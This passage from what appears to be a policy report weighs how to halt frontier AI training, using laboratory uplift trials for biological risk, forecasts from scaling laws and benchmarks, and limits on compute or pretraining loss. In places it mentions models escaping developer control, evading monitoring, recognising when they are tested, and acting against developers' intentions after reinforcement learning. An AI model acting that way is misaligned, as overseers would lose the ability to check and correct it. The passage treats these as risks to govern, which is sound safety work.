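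trigger = D − g × (L + T + R) − E.

With trials every six months and the other numbers unchanged, the trigger is 25 − (8 + 6 + 4) = 7%, and each trial needs about 2,210 people per group. On these assumptions, a halt rule that stops only new runs would not work with Righetti's twice-yearly schedule.

The most useful fix is to halt runs in progress as well. The formula then no longer includes the length of a run, because no run continues after a bad result. The trigger rises to 11%, and the trial shrinks to 317 people per group. If a standing team also cuts the lag to 2.5 months, the trigger rises to 16.5% and 110 people per group are enough. That is less than one and a half times the size of the Active Site trial, so a halt rule based on twice-yearly trials is feasible if growth is no faster than one percentage point a month.

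Under a halt rule based on trials, developers could pause each run when its model became as capable as the ones that triggered the halt, instead of stopping every run on the day of the result. Anthropic's 2025 policy takes this approach in a related case. If a model turned out to need stricter security than Anthropic could provide, the company would not train another model that was equally or more capable. Staff would compare each model in pretraining with the one already tested, and pause the run when its effective compute reached that of the tested model.

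This requires a proxy measure, but only to judge which of two models is stronger, which is easier than predicting how much either would help a novice. A rule covering several companies would need a common scale for comparing their models, and would have to deal with models that are weaker overall but better at biology.

Another option is to require a fresh result for every run, which removes the interval from the formula but leaves expensive chips idle while developers wait. A continuous trial would shorten the wait only if it enrolled many people each month. A laboratory that enrolled 25 people per group each month would need eight months to reach 197 per group, and by then the models the earliest participants had used would be outdated. To reach 197 in two months, it would have to enroll almost 100 per group each month.

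### Jumps between generations

The growth rate in the formula is an average, and the next generation of models may differ from it greatly. Success rates on laboratory projects are prone to jumps because several steps all have to work. Suppose a project has three independent steps and novices succeed at each 40% of the time. Only 0.4³ ≈ 6% finish. If better models raise the success rate at each step to 63%, then 0.63³ ≈ 25% finish. A moderate improvement at every step raises the completion rate from roughly Active Site's internet-only rate to the danger level. Real steps aren't independent, since people who are good at one tend to be good at others, which makes the rise less steep.

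One kind of mistake can also hold back many people at once. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial. Before doing any work by hand in the molecular cloning task, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

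Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the group's 77 members would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who choose well may also be more skilled at manual work. Still, correcting mistakes at one stage could add 16 points, more than the 12 points that the worked example allowed for a whole year's progress.

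Scores on knowledge tests have also risen quickly. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test to comfortably exceeding them. The Active Site result shows that such gains don't necessarily help novices in a laboratory right away, but they may build up and start to help once some other obstacle disappears.

Researchers can get some warning of a jump by scoring each step separately, as experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested for complex tasks. If novices manage every step but one, a low overall success rate can hide how close they are to succeeding. Developers can also make the jumps smaller. Under the 2025 policy, if a model was just below a threshold, a designated officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. A halt rule could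 include a similar band below the trigger, where developers could train only slightly stronger models until they had the next trial's results.

### Improvements without a new run

A rule that stops only "the next run" would let developers keep improving the models they already have. They can apply more reinforcement learning to an old base model and get a much stronger one without repeating pretraining. Anthropic attributed its estimate of 35-fold yearly growth to more computing (4.2-fold), better algorithms (2.8-fold) and improvements after pretraining (3-fold). The last figure was an informal estimate, but it accounts for nearly a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic had no good way to measure such improvements, so it scheduled tests for them by the calendar.

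The remedy is to define a run more broadly, as any further training of a model above a small allowance. Developers would have to add up all the training since the last tested version, so that they couldn't split a large run into many small ones. The allowance could follow Anthropic's 2023 policy, which treated a model as dangerous if post-training for less than 1% of its total training cost could make it dangerous. Halting this kind of training is practical, since the run that OpenAI postponed in August 2026 was reinforcement learning.

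No definition of a run will cover improvements that happen outside training. Users gain practice, and as Righetti noted, outsiders may take months to develop tools that make a model more useful. The safety margin has to cover some of these gains, or developers need safeguards they can strengthen during a halt.

### Experts as an early warning

Researchers might also gain time by testing experts, who may benefit from AI sooner than novices do. An expert knows what to ask, notices when an answer is wrong and has the skill to act on a right one. A model may therefore help a trained biologist past a specific obstacle well before it can guide a beginner through a whole project. If so, a rule based on novices would halt training only after experts had been getting dangerous help for some time. Some past attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make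 biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators blamed a government biodefence researcher for the anthrax letters of 2001.

Novices far outnumber experts, however. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million people would contain 300 of them, while its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would contain 0.2 on average. That is a reason to set the danger level for novices, but a rule could still use experts' results as the trigger. If experts gained dangerous help six months before novices did, using their results would offset most of an eight-month lag in the evidence.

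The evidence that experts benefit first is suggestive at best. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with the model wrote significantly better plans than those with only the internet, whereas Active Site's novices showed no significant gain. But the biologists had newer models than the novices and worked only on paper. Anthropic's 2025 policy also puts its thresholds in the opposite order, with the lower one concerning significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds and the higher one concerning substantial help for state programmes with expert teams.

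Both orderings can be right because the tasks differ. Experts have little to gain on work they can already do, and may need a very capable model for work that nobody has done before. An expert trial would give early warning about novices only if it used established tasks that the participants had never done, such as standard virology work attempted by biologists from another speciality.

Such trials are harder to run. Righetti expects expert teams to be harder to recruit than novices, and success to be harder to define for original research than for established methods. The work also needs stricter oversight because the results could be dangerous. Cost is a problem in other fields too. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

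Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do, and these differences can hide the effect of the model. In a crossover design, each person does two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and half the participants start with AI. Researchers can then compare each person's two results. When the outcome is a score or a completion time, the number of people needed falls to (1 − ρ)/2 of the number for two separate groups, where ρ is the correlation between a person's results on the two tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial would need 50 experts instead of 200. Each would have to spend twice as long in the laboratory, though, and whatever they learned from the model on the first task could help them on the second.

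In February 2026, Righetti urged researchers to start piloting designs for expert trials. A halt rule would also need an estimate from these trials of how many months experts are ahead of novices. Researchers could get a first estimate by testing experts and novices on the same tasks with several successive generations of models.

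## The case for forecasting uplift before training begins

A forecast can stop the training run that would produce a dangerous model, which no trial of that model can do. It uses evidence that exists before the run starts, so developers don't have to wait for participants to finish, and the safety margin doesn't have to cover progress made in the meantime. The formula for the trigger shrinks to

trigger = D − E,

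where D is still the danger level and E now allows for error in the forecast. If forecasters could predict novices' success rate to within 5 points, developers could train any model whose forecast was at least 5 points below the danger level.

Developers already make forecasts for commercial reasons. Because a frontier run is expensive, they test ideas on small models and extrapolate before committing to a large one. A halt rule would rely on methods that developers want to be accurate anyway.

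A forecast of uplift uses the amount of computation and data to predict a model's pretraining loss, the loss to predict its benchmark scores, and the scores to predict how much the model will help people. Researchers have tested the first two predictions many times, with fairly good results as long as the training method stays the same, but there is hardly any data on the third.

### Where forecasts come from

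The oldest method is to train a series of small models in the same way as the planned one, find the pattern in their results, and extend it to the planned model's size. This works before the large run starts and costs a small fraction as much.

Developers can also extrapolate from early checkpoints of the run itself. Training has begun by then, but a warning a tenth of the way through still leaves time to stop the rest. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that predicts a model's later benchmark scores from its scores and losses so far. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional fitted curve.

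The same approach works for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve with three unknowns: the highest success rate the method can reach, how efficiently extra computation moves it toward that rate, and the curve's midpoint. In a run that took 100,000 hours of chip time, a curve fitted to the early stages closely matched the final result.

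Outsiders usually can't see small models or checkpoints, but they can extend trends across released models, such as the rise of about 14 points a year on the Epoch index. A government could do this without any developer's cooperation. But trends break, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an acceleration that roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Claude Mythos Preview as a jump of that size. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but kept the details secret, so outsiders had little chance of predicting the jump. Anthropic's own small-scale experiments may have given the company some warning.

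### From computation to pretraining loss

The best-known formula for the first link comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the trigger formula, it is

loss = m + a / N^α + b / W^β.

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and W is the amount of training data, counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The constant m is the loss that would remain with infinite parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b set how much the model's limited size and data add to that minimum, and the exponents α and β set how fast these additions shrink as N and W grow. With α = 0.3, a model ten times larger has half the size-related loss, since 10^0.3 ≈ 2. Training takes roughly 6 × N × W arithmetic operations, so the formula also relates loss to computation.

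Developers find the five constants by fitting the formula to small runs. They then insert the N and W of the large run to predict its loss.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early public demonstration. OpenAI fitted a similar curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But it warned that some abilities were hard to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had scored worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

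The formula describes what happens when developers enlarge a model without changing how they train it, but developers often change their training methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 because he wanted loss to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the first line for another nine months would have predicted a fall of 0.017, whereas the second line gives 0.117.

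An error of that size can mean that a capability expected in years arrives in months. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, and that Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's and Anthropic's data. Getting from there to 0.70 would take OpenAI about a year and a half at the old rate, but only two and a half months at the new one.

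Neither number means the formula has failed, because a new training method has its own constants, which a developer can measure by running small models with that method. A regulator that has only last year's constants, or only the amount of computation, will make badly wrong forecasts. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which several American laws apply, although some of those models were the most capable available.

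### From loss to benchmark scores

Forecasters next have to turn a loss into a score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common formula,

y = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where x is the loss, y is the performance on a task, and a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models (with different values from those above). They re-examined 46 tasks from earlier research and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for such a formula to work. On the others, scores fell as models grew, rose and fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up. Even the text on which researchers measured loss could reverse the apparent order of two sets of training data.

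That result is weaker evidence against forecasting than it seems. The models were small, and some tasks probably showed no trend because the models differed too little. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work showing that loss corresponds to capability across changes in a model's size and design, as long as its pretraining data stays the same. A developer planning a larger version of an existing model can meet that condition fairly well, but a regulator comparing two companies' models cannot.

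The most worrying tasks for a halt rule are those on which scores stay flat and then rise suddenly. If every small model scores zero on a hard virology test, a forecaster has no trend to extend, and the first model to score well may already be dangerous. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by giving models part of the worked solution to each problem, or letting a stronger model influence the answer, so that even weak models get some problems right. Scores rose smoothly as the amount of help increased.

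In its plainest form, their law is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)),

where C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the amount of help, and the three βs are fitted constants. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Forecasters fit it to small models that had various amounts of help, then set H to zero and C to the size of the planned model.

The law predicted the target model's score on a test of school mathematics to within 3 percentage points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the target's computation. The true score was 25.9%, and a standard law fitted to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low. The median error across several families of models and three benchmarks fell from 21 points to 4.3. This is the best recent evidence that developers could foresee a sudden rise in a dangerous ability. The method doesn't require training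 a dangerous model, and researchers could apply it to biology questions that come with worked answers.

Forecasting still predicts only what researchers have thought to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The same objection applies to Pachocki's window between 0.70 and 0.68, because "transformative capabilities" doesn't specify a task or a score.

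### Gains from reinforcement learning

Loss has a bigger gap as a predictor, which is that developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but pointed out that it doesn't depend on the later stage at all. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own losses to make the argument. 机器之心 gives the figures for his comparison, in which the index is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

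| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within a company. Three successive Claude models had the same loss, but their scores rose by more than ten points. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, which is about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss, so a forecast based on loss alone would have wrongly ranked it as more capable.

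Mowshowitz also observed that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the company's progress must have come from post-training. A halt rule based on loss would have missed that progress.

Loss predicts scores much better when post-training methods change slowly. Anthropic released four models in 2026 for which 机器之心 gives both a loss and a score: Fable 5 (0.250 and 169.9), Fable 5.1 (0.248 and 174.6), Opus 5.5 (0.243 and 177.4) and Fable 5.2 (0.237 and 179.4). A straight line fitted to these four rises by about 0.65 points for every 0.001 fall in loss. For the internal model that Anthropic had in November, with a loss of 0.225, the line predicts a score of about 188, and the actual score was 186.3. The line overestimates the scores of two earlier internal models by about 4 and 2 points.

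An error of 2 points is small compared with 22, but four models are not many to fit a line to. The gain for a given fall in loss also varied. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 when loss fell by only 0.002, while Fable 5.2 gained about as much again when loss fell by 0.011.

Forecasters can therefore treat reinforcement learning as a separate link, and several teams have tried to predict it:

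- In small models trained under controlled conditions, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that pretraining loss strongly predicted performance after reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples may therefore reflect changes in how much reinforcement learning developers did and how well they did it.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tried reinforcement learning on early pretraining checkpoints. How often a checkpoint solved a problem in several attempts gave a cheap indication of whether the extra training would help.
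- *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) used existing post-trained versions of a base model to predict which problems a new round of post-training would fix. The median correlation was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another. This would suit a rule that covers further training of old models, but a new base model has no earlier versions to learn from.

A simpler correction is to add the release date. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in their scores. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of progress for such models. A forecaster could therefore add about 7 points for each year of expected progress in post-training. That would have accounted for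 less than a third of the jump from GPT-4o to o3, which took OpenAI under a year. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

The safest procedure is to update the forecast during the run. Developers could make a first forecast from small models, replace the predicted loss with the measured loss when pretraining ends, and replace the predicted gain from reinforcement learning with a curve fitted to the first weeks of that training. The end of pretraining is a natural point to halt because the model may not yet have gained much of its eventual ability.

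### Tests of pre-release checkpoints

By the last weeks of development, testers can measure benchmark scores, so they no longer need to predict them. From 2 to 9 April 2026, OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, with the separate filter that normally blocks biological content switched off. In those eight days, SecureBio ran four sets of questions and two sets of practical computer tasks, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the models.

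The newer checkpoint scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It outscored every model SecureBio had tested before and every human expert who had taken the test. It also outscored all the experts on similar tests of molecular biology, where it scored 56.2%, and particularly dangerous pathogens, where it scored 64.7%. It was strong on the practical tasks but set no records.

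With these scores, a forecaster no longer has to estimate the first two links of the chain or what reinforcement learning had added by then. But the scores came late in training. The checkpoints already refused risky requests fairly reliably, so OpenAI had evidently done much of the refusal training. Pretraining was over, and a halt in April could have stopped only a small part of the whole run. Developers can forecast early, with several uncertain links, or wait until fewer links are uncertain but little training is left to halt.

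Refusals also distort the scores. The checkpoint refused so many requests in a set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. Some of its refusals still contained part of the answer. On the test about dangerous pathogens, Claude Opus 4, an older model, refused more than 90% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. A trend fitted to raw scores therefore partly reflects how often models refuse. Since an attacker may get around the refusals or steal the weights, forecasters need to test versions that haven't been trained to refuse.

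SecureBio also judged that the models' tendency to withhold practical details probably limited the help they gave novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from their high-level advice. Experts reached this view by talking to the models, without testing any participants in a laboratory. Even with the finished scores, estimating uplift from them was still a matter of opinion.

### How errors pass down the chain

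An invented forecast shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose a developer plans a model with a loss 0.10 lower than its current one. Uplift from the current model is 5 points, and the danger level is an uplift of 20. The forecasters' estimates, with one standard deviation as the error, are:

| Link | Estimate | Error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to loss | a fall of 0.10 | 0.01 | 10% |
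| Loss to benchmark score | 2 points per 0.01 fall | 0.6 points | 30% |
| Benchmark score to uplift | 0.5 points per benchmark point | 0.4 points | 80% |

The benchmark score should rise by 10 × 2 = 20 points, and uplift by 20 × 0.5 = 10 points, from 5 to 15. When independent estimates multiply, the squares of their relative errors roughly add, so the relative error of the result is

√(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.86.

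The rise in uplift is therefore 10 points, give or take 8.6. If the errors follow a bell curve, the planned model has about a 28% chance of exceeding the danger level.

Better scaling laws would hardly change this number. If the developer knew the loss and the benchmark score exactly, the error would fall only from 8.6 to 8 points and the chance from 28% to 27%. Halving the error in the last link, from benchmark score to uplift, would lower the chance to about 16%. Most research on forecasting concerns the first two links, which contribute least to the uncertainty about uplift.

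The true error could also be larger than the sum, which is accurate only if mistakes in the different links are unrelated. An unexpected advance in reinforcement learning could raise benchmark scores and also make the model a better teacher for beginners, and both surprises would increase uplift.

### Why one trial cannot give the slope

Forecasting uplift requires an estimate of how much uplift each extra benchmark point brings, which is the slope of a line. A single trial gives only one point on that line, so researchers can't calculate the slope without adding an assumption, such as that a model scoring zero gives no uplift.

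Even under that assumption, the Active Site trial's result is too imprecise for a useful forecast. Its AI group did 1.4 points worse than the internet-only group, and the result is compatible with a true uplift of anywhere from about minus 9 to plus 6 points. Suppose the models averaged 40% on some virology benchmark. A straight line from zero through the result would then predict an uplift of between minus 13 and plus 9 points for a model that scored 60%. The best single estimate would be negative, implying that better models make novices perform worse. The 40% score is invented, and a real one would be hard to choose because participants switched between several models.

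Uplift also doesn't have to rise steadily. Success rates in the laboratory are prone to jumps, and researchers can't tell a jump from a steady rise with only one trial.

Several trials can estimate the slope, although extrapolation magnifies their errors. Suppose researchers test successive generations of models, each ahead of the last by the same amount on the benchmark, and the true relationship is a straight line. Each trial has 100 people per group and so an error of about 8 points. The error in the forecast for the next generation is then:

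| Trials completed | Error in the next forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 | ± 18 points |
| 3 | ± 12 points |
| 4 | ± 10 points |
| 5 | ± 8 points |

After two trials, the forecast could be off by nearly 20 points, the danger level itself. After five, it is about as precise as a direct trial of the new model, and it is available before that model exists. With two trials a year, the fifth would start two years after the first.

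Researchers could save that time by testing several generations at once. METR's pilot on a software task already assigned people at random to an older or a newer model. A laboratory trial with five generations of models and an internet-only group, at 100 people each, would need 600 people and give five points on the line. Developers would have to keep old models available in versions that don't refuse requests, and researchers would still have to extrapolate beyond the newest model. But this is probably the most valuable way to improve a forecast of uplift. It would also let researchers check whether Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to estimate uplift from benchmark scores works in biology.

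### A forecast as a trigger

The developer is best placed to make the forecast because it has the results of its small runs and knows how it plans to train the large one, but it also has the most to gain from a low forecast. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that, once regulation had matured, a risky run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. Such an auditor would need to see the developer's most closely guarded data. This access has become more realistic. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees.

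Under a halt rule, the developer could file its forecast and the data behind it with these evaluators before the training run. The evaluators would make their own forecast from the same data, and the rule would apply to the higher of the two. Filing in advance would put the developer's expectation on record before anyone knows the result.

The probability that should stop a run depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that the planned model would exceed the danger level, M the cost of training it if it does, and F the cost of halting if it doesn't. Halting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

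p > F / (F + M).

If a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as a needless halt, the rule should stop any run with more than a 10% chance of producing a dangerous model. At 99 times as much harm, the limit falls to 1%. States would disagree about the size of these harms, and a pandemic could make the harm from a dangerous model enormous, so they would have to agree on a probability before any particular company's run depended on it.

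The planned model in the example above had a 28% chance of exceeding the danger level, so either limit would rule it out. The developer could train a smaller model instead, and its forecast would be more certain because the error in this example is 86% of the predicted rise. The developer could plan a rise of about 7 points instead of 10 under the 10% limit, or about 5 points under the 1% limit. A better estimate of the last link would permit larger rises, which would give developers a commercial reason to pay for laboratory trials.

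If a forecast is too low, the developer may find out in time. The filed forecast should include a range for the loss at the end of pretraining, for the early results of reinforcement learning and for scores at agreed checkpoints. If a result fell outside its range, the developer would pause the run until the evaluators had made a new forecast. These checks catch errors in the first two links. If benchmark scores match the forecast but the model helps novices far more than expected, no check during training will reveal the error, and the developer will learn of it from a trial of the finished model or from its users.

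Forecasts that are too high are harder to correct. After a halt, nobody trains the model, so nobody learns whether it would have been dangerous, and a company that has lost months of work can always say it would have been safe. The evaluators' record on the runs they allowed helps somewhat, but it builds up slowly. If they correctly gave each of 20 permitted runs a 10% chance of exceeding the danger level, they should expect two dangerous models, but there would still be a 12% chance of none. Twenty frontier runs without a dangerous model would therefore be only weak evidence that the evaluators had been too cautious.

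A halt could instead end with a test. The developer would train a smaller version that the rule permits, and researchers would run a laboratory trial on it while the larger run was on hold. If uplift was well below the forecast for the smaller model, the evaluators would lower their estimate of the slope and recalculate the risk of the larger one. The halt would last at least as long as the trial, which takes a standing team about 75 days.

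## The case for halting without waiting for trials

A halt could begin when a training run reaches a fixed limit that inspectors can check before or during the run, so no one would need to forecast uplift first. Developers would stop at the limit by default, and laboratory trials would then inform the decision on whether to raise it.

Supporters of such limits object to using trials as a trigger because they are slow and because each one tests for only some dangers. A trial of novices in a virology laboratory, for example, cannot show whether a model can break into computer networks or escape its developer's control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* extends this argument to every test of dangerous capabilities, because no test can find a failure that its designers never thought of. A limit on training also covers unforeseen dangers, because the models that might pose them are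 never trained.

### Limits on computation

The simplest limit is on the amount of computation. Regulators can count it, and the European Union's AI Act already uses it to decide which models need closer scrutiny. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes it as a pragmatic but indirect measure of risk. It distinguishes the total number of operations in a training run from the number that a cluster of chips can perform each second, and mentions 10^25 operations and 10^20 operations per second as figures found in regulatory proposals. Together they give an inspector the time a run would need to reach the limit. If the chips work at 40% of their top speed, it is

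10^25 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

An inspector can do this sum before the run starts, knowing only which chips the company has.

The "Compute Pause Button" would enforce the limit partly through the chips. Manufacturers could build in a cap on operations, restrict how many chips can work together, or make chips stop working without a valid licence. Governments would also keep a register of chips and require sellers to identify their buyers. The paper compares this to income tax that an employer withholds before paying wages, which is easier to collect than a debt. Some of the hardware doesn't exist in a usable form yet.

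Tests of capability would be used only to adjust the limit. If a new model matches an older one's scores with less computation, regulators would lower the limit to reflect the gain. A simple rule would be

new limit = old limit × (operations needed now / operations needed before).

If a score that used to take 10^26 operations now takes 4 × 10^25, the limit falls by 60%. The paper recommends using broad sets of tests to measure such changes, and adding a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Human uplift trials could also inform where to set the limit, and could justify raising it.

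This adjustment also lags, because regulators learn about a more efficient method from a model already trained with it, and that model may be stronger than the limit was meant to allow. But benchmarks take days, so the margin can be much smaller than one that has to cover the length of a laboratory trial.

### Common limits on pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss would account for many of these efficiency gains immediately. If a company learns to train the same model with half the computation, it can reach a lower loss under a fixed limit on computation, but not under a limit on loss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers limiting loss to limiting computation for this reason.

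In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, and on other measurements. Developers would agree on a first limit and on what they had to achieve before exceeding it, then set later limits the same way. His example of such a requirement was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expected current methods of checking models to get worse, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

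Developers can measure loss during pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit. When Pachocki published his proposal, OpenAI's best internal model was about 75 days from a loss of 0.70, at the rate of improvement Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities to begin at that loss. A standing team would also need about 75 days for a laboratory trial, so if it had started testing the best available model on the day of publication, its result would have arrived just as OpenAI reached 0.70.

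Developers split text into tokens differently, so comparing their models' losses per token can mislead. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,690, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of words would fix this. OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard, and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

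Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's idea but saw three drawbacks, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply. First, loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, developers could easily make the measured loss worse without weakening the model. Third, he feared that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments, or sets of practice tasks, for this training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

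Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game loss. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick. To find subtler ones, they would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear, such as a company that switches its models from next-token prediction to a different training objective. Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures.

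The shift to reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because auditing pretraining cannot prevent it. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger models despite the limit. They still support the limit because they think it would slow progress and developers could later extend an existing standard to post-training.

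Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would fill much of the gap, but developers can't know how capable a model will be after reinforcement learning until much of that training is done.

### Approval before training

A regulator could instead judge each run separately. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system for the United States, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Any developer planning a run above some large amount of computation would first need a training authorisation. The application would describe the model, the timetable and how the model's capabilities were expected to progress, and the regulator would verify that the agreed safety and security measures were in place.

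The regulator would then monitor the training and, while it was under way, set the requirements for deployment. During the same period, the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each requirement. The developer would run the experiments after training and could deploy the model only if it passed.

*Certified Safe* also recommends considering estimates of capability at checkpoints to find out how predictable and manageable a run is. A halt rule could make these estimates binding. For example, if a developer forecast a score of 40% on a virology test halfway through the run and the checkpoint scored 55%, the authorisation would lapse until the developer explained the difference and filed a new forecast.

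This is more flexible than a general limit because the regulator can refuse a modest run that uses an unusually efficient method and approve a larger one with a narrow purpose. But whether a company has to apply still depends on how much computation it uses. *Certified Safe* lists several main difficulties, including that this filter may be inadequate and that a company might use an unapproved model internally.

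Approval also relies on the forecasts whose least reliable step is inferring uplift from benchmark scores. But if forecasters can't say whether a model will help novices build a weapon, a regulator that requires evidence of safety refuses the run, whereas a rule that requires evidence of danger before halting lets it go ahead.

### How a slow trial prolongs a halt

American drug law shows how much this default matters. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous antifreeze killed more than 100 people, and Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* notes that if the Food and Drug Administration didn't refuse a drug within 60 days, the company could start selling it. Amendments in 1962 extended the deadline to 180 days, required clinical trials of both safety and effectiveness, and made companies wait for the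 agency's approval before selling.

Using an uplift trial as a trigger resembles the 1938 system because developers may continue until someone finds a danger. The longer the trial takes, the more models improve before the result. If developers instead have to stop at a limit until a trial supports continuing, a longer trial extends the halt without using up the safety margin.

Suppose uplift from new models would normally rise by one percentage point a month. Under the default halt, developers may take one step beyond the limit after each satisfactory trial. Suppose also that each step takes a month of training and adds two percentage points of uplift.

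| Length of trial | Trial as trigger: rise in uplift before the result | Default halt: average rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 2.5 points | 0.57 points |
| 8 months | 8 points | 0.22 points |
| 12 months | 12 points | 0.15 points |

With the default halt, uplift never rises by more than two points between trials, however long the trials take. In practice, this limits how fast uplift can rise, and longer trials lower that limit.

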